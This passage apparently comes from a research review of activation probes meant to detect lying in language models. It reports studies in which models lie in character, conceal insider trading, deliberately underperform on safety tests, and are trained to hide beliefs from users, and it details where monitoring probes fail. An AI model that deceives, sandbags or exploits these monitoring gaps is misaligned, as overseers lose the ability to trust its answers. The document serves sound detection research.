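Models that play characters provide a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer yes-or-no questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Each model also answered the same questions in its ordinary role as an assistant, and a person checked the resulting 8,916 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

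Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested separated the two sets of answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt alone. The researchers therefore put both sets of answers after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, making the wrong answer more likely. In another, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule that the wrong answer, "[11]", follows. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

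| Probe's training examples | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Wrong answer likelier | Wrong answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
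| New mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the earlier probes had learned to detect something close to whether the model follows instructions. An example from Natarajan and colleagues fits this interpretation. They told a model to play a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation, then asked it, as an airline executive, whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX software faults before the crashes. A probe trained on Apollo's pair flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may do this when the role calls for a lie.

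The new mixture in the table combines simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, some plain and some negated, with questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer. Each question appears with the right answer and with the wrong one, labelled by whether the answer is correct. These questions keep truth from correlating with obedience or likelihood. The new training data is also all made up, so the earlier probes failed because too many properties changed together in their data, not simply because it was artificial.

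The perfect scores in the last two columns are weaker evidence than the result for the characters, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the side effects those columns test, whereas the mixture contains no characters. There are probably more side effects to find. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for side effects almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

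### Lies of different kinds

Apollo's probe did well on some scenarios far from its training data. Natarajan and colleagues report that it scored above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. They applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten collections of deceptive and honest replies that the model wrote itself. Several collections came from the MASK benchmark, which gives models a reason to lie. They also wrote 16 new pairs of instructions, each aimed at one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

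| Test | Apollo's pair | Best of the 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates the method's performance, because the researchers picked the best pair for each test after seeing the results. The single probe they chose in advance averaged 0.721. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The researchers conclude that no single probe will catch every type of deception, and that developers should decide which type worries them and build a probe for it.

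Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open models. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets at the usual threshold. In the hardest dataset, the model is asked whether it knows the answers to hazardous questions that it has shown it can answer, and it says that it doesn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, far worse than guessing.

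Al Zami and colleagues then found that these lies can often be identified from their wording alone. Of the 139 lies by the Llama model, 125 are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects deception. A more useful test compares 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The researchers used this comparison to test directions built from role-play, which they computed by subtracting a model's average activation as honest characters from its average as deceptive ones. In Llama, these directions did no better than random ones.

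They had more success with a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They asked each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places, and inserted the same denial after each. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Even the best of six detectors caught fewer than half of the lies at a false alarm rate of 1% on honest answers.

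Deception probes can work on models of very different sizes, at least when researchers prompt the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe separately on 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and tested it on trivia questions with 64 different prompts that encourage lying. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and more capable models tended to have higher scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

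Kumar's results are less encouraging, because the probes were tested on a different kind of lie from the one they were trained on. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK. One trained on role-play scored 0.222, compared with 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter version. The study covers only one family of models, but it suggests the data gap can widen with scale even when a probe for any one kind of lie works well in large models.

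### Told to lie, or lying unprompted

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed deception, the prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. For spontaneous deception, the prompts described a situation that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to, and another language model judged whether each reply was honest.

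Probes trained on uninstructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on uninstructed deception, a modest loss compared with 0.934 for probes trained and tested on uninstructed deception. The loss was much larger when the probe had to name the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it labelled 99.5% of honest replies correctly but recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. After training on uninstructed examples, it recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

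The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so they are related but far from identical. The instructed direction also steered the model better. When Luikham added each direction on the uninstructed prompts, the judge's average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100 with the instructed direction and to 46 with the uninstructed one. Artificial examples may therefore be better for finding a way to cause a behaviour than for detecting it.

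Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that finds them also finds the obvious ones. The noisier labels from the judge may also have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the prompts. The study used one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, so even the "spontaneous" deception took place in invented situations. The model wrote its own replies in both settings, whereas Apollo's recipe inserts replies the model did not write. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Kirch and colleagues in which probes did worse after training on text the model had not written.

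Training probes on more varied data has had mixed results. Kumar's probes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to chance when the model wrote like a pirate or a poet, but after training on four such styles, they averaged 0.983 on four others. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, however, median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains in some models and losses in others. Results from the new data mixture of von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this is because variety helps when it separates lying from a particular side effect, and adding more pairs doesn't do that if the instruction still predicts the label.

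### Probes on Gemini

The closest test on a frontier developer's own model looks at requests for help with cyberattacks rather than truth or deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting these requests in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts labelled the short attack requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. The harmless data also includes real user traffic, with the training and test traffic coming from different Google products. The results led Google to deploy such probes in public versions of Gemini.

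The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. To make a long attack, they inserted a harmful request into a large body of computer code. A probe that averages over tokens fails here because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. An attack of 100 tokens scores 5 by itself, but −0.999 when surrounded by 900,000 tokens of harmless code.

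Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average avoids this dilution, but with so many tokens, some harmless ones will score highly by chance. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that takes a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
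|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The windows worked nearly as well with short training data, so a better way to combine tokens can sometimes substitute for more realistic examples. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain and the probe handled the rest, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, although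 the error margins were wide.

These results show that a probe can be useful on a leading developer's model with real traffic, and that input length alone can make a seemingly accurate probe fail. They don't establish that a deception probe would work there, because an expert can label a request for help with an attack from its text, while a lie depends on what the model believes. The available evidence on detecting deception in a commercial model is discouraging. Cooney and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though a result from one model can't show whether its size was the reason.

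### Whether the model is lying at all

A probe can also score poorly because the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently call deceptive.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden misleads its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to give them when it sees that name.

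Role-play also makes it hard to decide what counts as deception. Smith and colleagues used a MASK scenario in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character, and also described its own posture as "ramrod straight", as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, so it might be correct for a probe not to flag such replies.

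A prompt can also change what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after prompts from MASK, it almost always identified itself as Gemini once told to stop role-playing. A benchmark that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

Wrong labels also affect existing benchmarks. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the Llama answers in one Liars' Bench dataset, where models under pressure choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. Its judgements differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but if labels were wrong at those rates, even a perfect lie detector would score poorly.

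To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each to hold a belief that it states in its written reasoning but denies in its replies. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms, but when the user asked about their gender, it said it had no information. On unfamiliar tasks, the models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time if based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% if based on Qwen 3.6, so the belief was not just a memorised answer.

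On these models, the median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still picked up some signal but its threshold was badly placed. The training was not the main cause, because the probe also scored 0.50 when the researchers only prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the same secret about gender. This suggests that the probe can't handle this kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of only 0.65 on the trained models.

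A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had discarded the trained models' replies when the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. They must detect what a model believes before they can prove it is lying, so their test can include only lies that some method already detects. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may deceive without writing anything down. Developers would most need a probe for those lies, and no current benchmark can measure how well one would work.
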